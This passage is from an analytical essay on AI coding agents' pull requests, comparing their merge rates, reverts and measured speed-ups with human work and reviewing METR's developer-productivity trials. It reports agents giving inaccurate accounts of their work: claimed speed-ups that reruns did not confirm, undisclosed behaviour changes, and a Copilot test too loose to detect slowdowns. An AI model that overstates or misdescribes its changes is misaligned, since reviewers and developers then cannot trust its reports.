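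Some pull requests were closed without a human decision. Alam and colleagues attributed 30 closures to inactivity, and 27 of those requests came from Devin, which closes its own requests after a week without activity. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found 23 requests that failed because of the agent's provider, for example when Copilot reached a usage limit.

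Peralta and colleagues sorted 353 rejections into broader categories. They attributed 35.7 per cent to the agent and 31.2 per cent to the project's workflow, and found no visible reason for the other 33.1 per cent. They conclude that rejections greatly overstate agents' errors. That is true if every rejection counts as an error, but the agent was at fault in 53 per cent of the rejections with a visible reason. If the unexplained rejections are similar, agents caused about half of the total.

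Other studies report very different shares of unexplained rejections. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) gives a figure of 67.9 per cent, because it looked for clear feedback from a reviewer. Peralta and colleagues also accepted evidence such as a failed automatic check, and had first removed pull requests without any human comments. Alam and colleagues traced linked issues to see whether someone else had fixed the bug, which left very few rejections unexplained.

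### The same two lines from an agent and a person

In crewAI, a framework for building AI agents, Devin opened a pull request that deleted two lines of code. According to its description, the lines duplicated results in the text sent to the language model. An automated review appeared two minutes later under a maintainer's name, but nobody approved the change, and Devin closed it after eight days. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved it within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

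*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,059 pull requests from AI agents, nearly all from Devin, with 953 from humans in crewAI and four other projects. The projects merged 41 per cent of the agents' requests and 80 per cent of the humans'. Among requests that someone other than the author had approved, they merged 95 per cent of the agents' and 96 per cent of the humans'.

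Much of the gap arose because people could merge their own work. Among pull requests that nobody else had approved, 61 per cent of those from humans were merged, usually by the author, compared with 12 per cent of those from agents. If only merges by someone other than the author count, the rate was 39 per cent for agents and 35 per cent for humans. Agents were still less likely to get an approval, even for changes of similar size in the same project. The crewAI case suggests that code quality was not always the reason.

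The main part of the study covers 1,105 closed pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster. Projects merged 57 per cent of them. They merged 77 per cent of the requests from the project owner's account and 6 per cent (3 of 48) of those from accounts with no recognised connection to the project. Projects that had merged at most 40 per cent of their previous agent requests merged 33 per cent of the new ones, compared with 84 per cent for projects that had merged over 90 per cent.

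For Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, developers merging their own agent's work accounted for between 81 and 95 per cent of merges, and they often merged it very quickly. The owner of wavesurfer.js, a library for displaying sound, merged a Codex change four minutes after opening it. The change was supposed to stop the program from repeating some calculations whenever a user zoomed in. But the code never stored the value that it later checked for, so with decoded audio the program kept repeating them.

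### Merged speed-ups, measured

Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged changes to see whether they delivered the promised improvement. They timed the old and new code on three sizes of input, 12 times each. Eighteen changes worked, three helped less than the agent had claimed, and nine made no significant difference or slowed the program down.

The tests that came with these changes were little help in telling which was which. In 28 cases the tests would run on the old code, and in 17 of those they passed. Such a test can usefully confirm that the new code still gives the same results, but it can't show that the code is faster. One test that Copilot wrote for the build tool Rsbuild requires a function to process 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds. The old code took about 0.04 milliseconds, so the test would fail only if the function became more than 2,000 times slower.

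The tests also didn't reliably catch changes to existing behaviour. Fourteen of the 30 changes altered what the program did in ways their descriptions didn't mention. In java-util, a Java library, an agent replaced a simple search with a binary search, which is much faster on long lists but needs them to be in order. On 600 keys the new version was 4.8 times as fast. But it failed to find a key if someone had added the keys in descending order, which the project later had to fix.

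These 30 changes don't give a reliable failure rate for merged code, because Qi and colleagues chose ones that were easy to run in isolation, which favoured small changes whose benefits can easily vanish. They also reran 23 rejected changes and reproduced only six of the claimed improvements. But they chose and tested the rejected changes differently from the merged ones, so the results can't show whether maintainers tend to pick the better changes.

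Projects also merge AI-generated refactorings that introduce faults code analysers can detect. Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming (2026), in *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests*, examined 438 refactoring requests with two such analysers. Of the 322 that projects merged, 129 introduced new warnings from Pylint, which checks code quality, and 27 introduced new warnings from Bandit, which checks security. Most of the Pylint warnings concerned conventions such as line length, and many of the changes also removed old warnings, so merging them may have been sensible.

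### Ninety days after the merge

Projects that merge a lot of bad agent code might later remove it. Kraishan followed 26,283 merged requests for 90 days, looking for later changes to the file each request had changed most. Messages indicating that someone had undone a change followed 6.1 per cent of Codex's requests, 14.5 per cent of Devin's and 11.5 per cent of human requests. The other three agents' rates were too close to the human rate to distinguish from it.

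This is reassuring, but the measure is crude. It misses bad code that someone rewrote without saying so, and a message about undoing a change may refer to a different change to the same file. The comparison is also imprecise because the human requests came from 810 projects, while at least 8,000 of the 17,756 merged Codex requests came from other projects. Codex's low rate may partly reflect projects where one developer merges everything and rarely rechecks it.

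Kraishan also measured follow-up changes per hundred lines of the original request. The median was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people, but this gap could come from the length of the requests rather than from more stable code. Claude Code's typical request was nearly ten times as long (495 lines compared with 52), so its rate would be about a tenth as high even if both kinds of request needed the same number of follow-up changes.

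Measuring how long code survives unchanged gives a less favorable result. Rahman and Shihab, cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), found that developers modified agents' code less often than human code, but when they did, they were more often correcting a mistake than adapting the code to a new need.

### Why real merge rates are higher than METR's

Before any correction for noise, the maintainers in METR's study would have merged 39.5 per cent of the AI patches that passed their tests, or about 23 per cent of all patches. In AIDev, projects merged 71.5 per cent of AI agents' pull requests. The two figures are compatible because they describe different decisions.

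In METR's study, maintainers judged strangers' code, and nobody could revise it. The closest match in AIDev is the pull requests from Copilot and Devin, because these agents can't merge their own requests, although the person who merges one may be the person who assigned the task. Projects merged 48 per cent of the two agents' requests. In the sample that Peralta and colleagues inspected, reviewers had visibly contributed to 35 per cent of the merged ones. Excluding that share leaves about 31 per cent of all the two agents' requests merged without visible help from reviewers. This figure is rough because the sample came from more popular projects, but it is much closer to METR's results than 71.5 per cent is.

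The rates in real projects are also higher because developers choose what to give an agent and can discard a poor result before anyone else sees it, whereas METR tested every model on the same issues. Developers seem to use agents more for some kinds of work than others. Watanabe and colleagues found changes to tests in 18.8 per cent of merged pull requests made with Claude Code and 4.5 per cent of those made without it.

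The typical pull request in AIDev is also small, at 61 to 96 changed lines for every agent except Claude Code. In *When Coding Agents Outpace Review*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 43 much larger tasks from real business software. The human-approved changes for these tasks had a median of 1,465 lines. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, earned 78 per cent of the available credit on average but fully completed only 6 of the 43 tasks. Size was barely related to the scores. Models did worst on tasks where they had to infer many of the requirements, and a developer could avoid giving an agent such tasks.

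Finally, standards differ between projects. METR's maintainers came from large, demanding ones. For performance changes, Qi and colleagues found a merge rate of 64 per cent in the least popular third of projects and 44 per cent in the most popular third. Other differences make real projects less likely to merge a change than METR's reviewers. For example, a project may close a good change because somebody else fixed the bug first, which couldn't happen in METR's review. The net effect could therefore vary a lot between projects.

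### Experienced developers with and without AI

Merge rates also don't show whether an agent saved anyone time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR that tested this. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from large projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each of the 246 tasks was randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

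The developers worked until they were satisfied with the code, submitted it for ordinary review and made any changes the reviewer wanted. The trial counted all of this time, so it measured how long the developers took to produce work the project would accept, which benchmark pass rates do not measure.

Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a 95 per cent interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20 per cent. So a developer's feeling of having saved time is poor evidence that an agent's output was useful.

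Becker and colleagues found evidence that five features of the trial contributed to the slowdown. One was unreliable output. The developers accepted less than 44 per cent of what the AI generated, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also knew their projects very well, and the AI lacked much of that unwritten knowledge. Becker and colleagues caution that AI might greatly speed up work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

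### A second trial that few wanted to join

In February, METR (2026) published results from a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4 per cent less time (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more).

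METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The trial was therefore losing the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time.

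An outside reanalysis supports this concern. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6 per cent overall, but 12 per cent on tasks where the developers had predicted a substantial benefit.

Time had become harder to record because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. Some also said that the quality of their finished code, or the number of tests and amount of documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. If so, tasks done with and without access to AI no longer produced equivalent work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that newer models materially speed up developers, but it gives no figure.

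Counting merged code avoids the problem of recording time, but the amount of work each line represents may change. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output there, though others at METR disagree. The estimate assumes that a line of code represents as much work as before. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47 per cent more lines with AI for tasks of the same expected length. If that also held at Anthropic, eight times as many lines would mean about 5.4 times as much coding work.

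### How much the cost of repairs explains

A model can do well on a benchmark but save little time, because code that passes the tests still needs work. METR's August 2025 study, which used issues from the first trial, allows a rough estimate of the effect. The AI's code passed the tests 38 per cent of the time, and passing code needed about 26 minutes of repair, compared with 78 minutes to do the average task by hand.

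A developer could give every task to the agent, keep the code that passes and do the other tasks by hand. If passing code were always ready to merge, this would save an average of about 30 minutes per task (0.38 × 78), before counting the time spent working with the agent. Repairing the passing code would take up about 10 of those minutes (0.38 × 26), reducing the saving from 38 to 25 per cent.

The developers in the trial took 19 per cent longer, or about 15 extra minutes on a 78-minute task. The benchmark-style estimate is therefore wrong by about 45 minutes, and the difference between passing tests and being ready to merge accounts for only 10 of them. The other 35 must have other causes. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took 9 per cent of the developers' time and waiting for it took 4 per cent, about 12 minutes in total. They also spent time on writing instructions and on output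 they then discarded. This calculation is only illustrative, because people in the trial worked alongside the AI rather than just handing it tasks.

AI code can save a lot of time even when few changes are accepted. In the same study, METR's reviewers rejected every change but estimated that repairs would take 42 minutes on average, 36 minutes less than doing the task by hand. If those estimates are right, a developer who could write the instructions and find the faults in less than 36 minutes would still save time. A developer who does other work while the agent runs could save more, though METR's second trial had particular trouble measuring that kind of saving.
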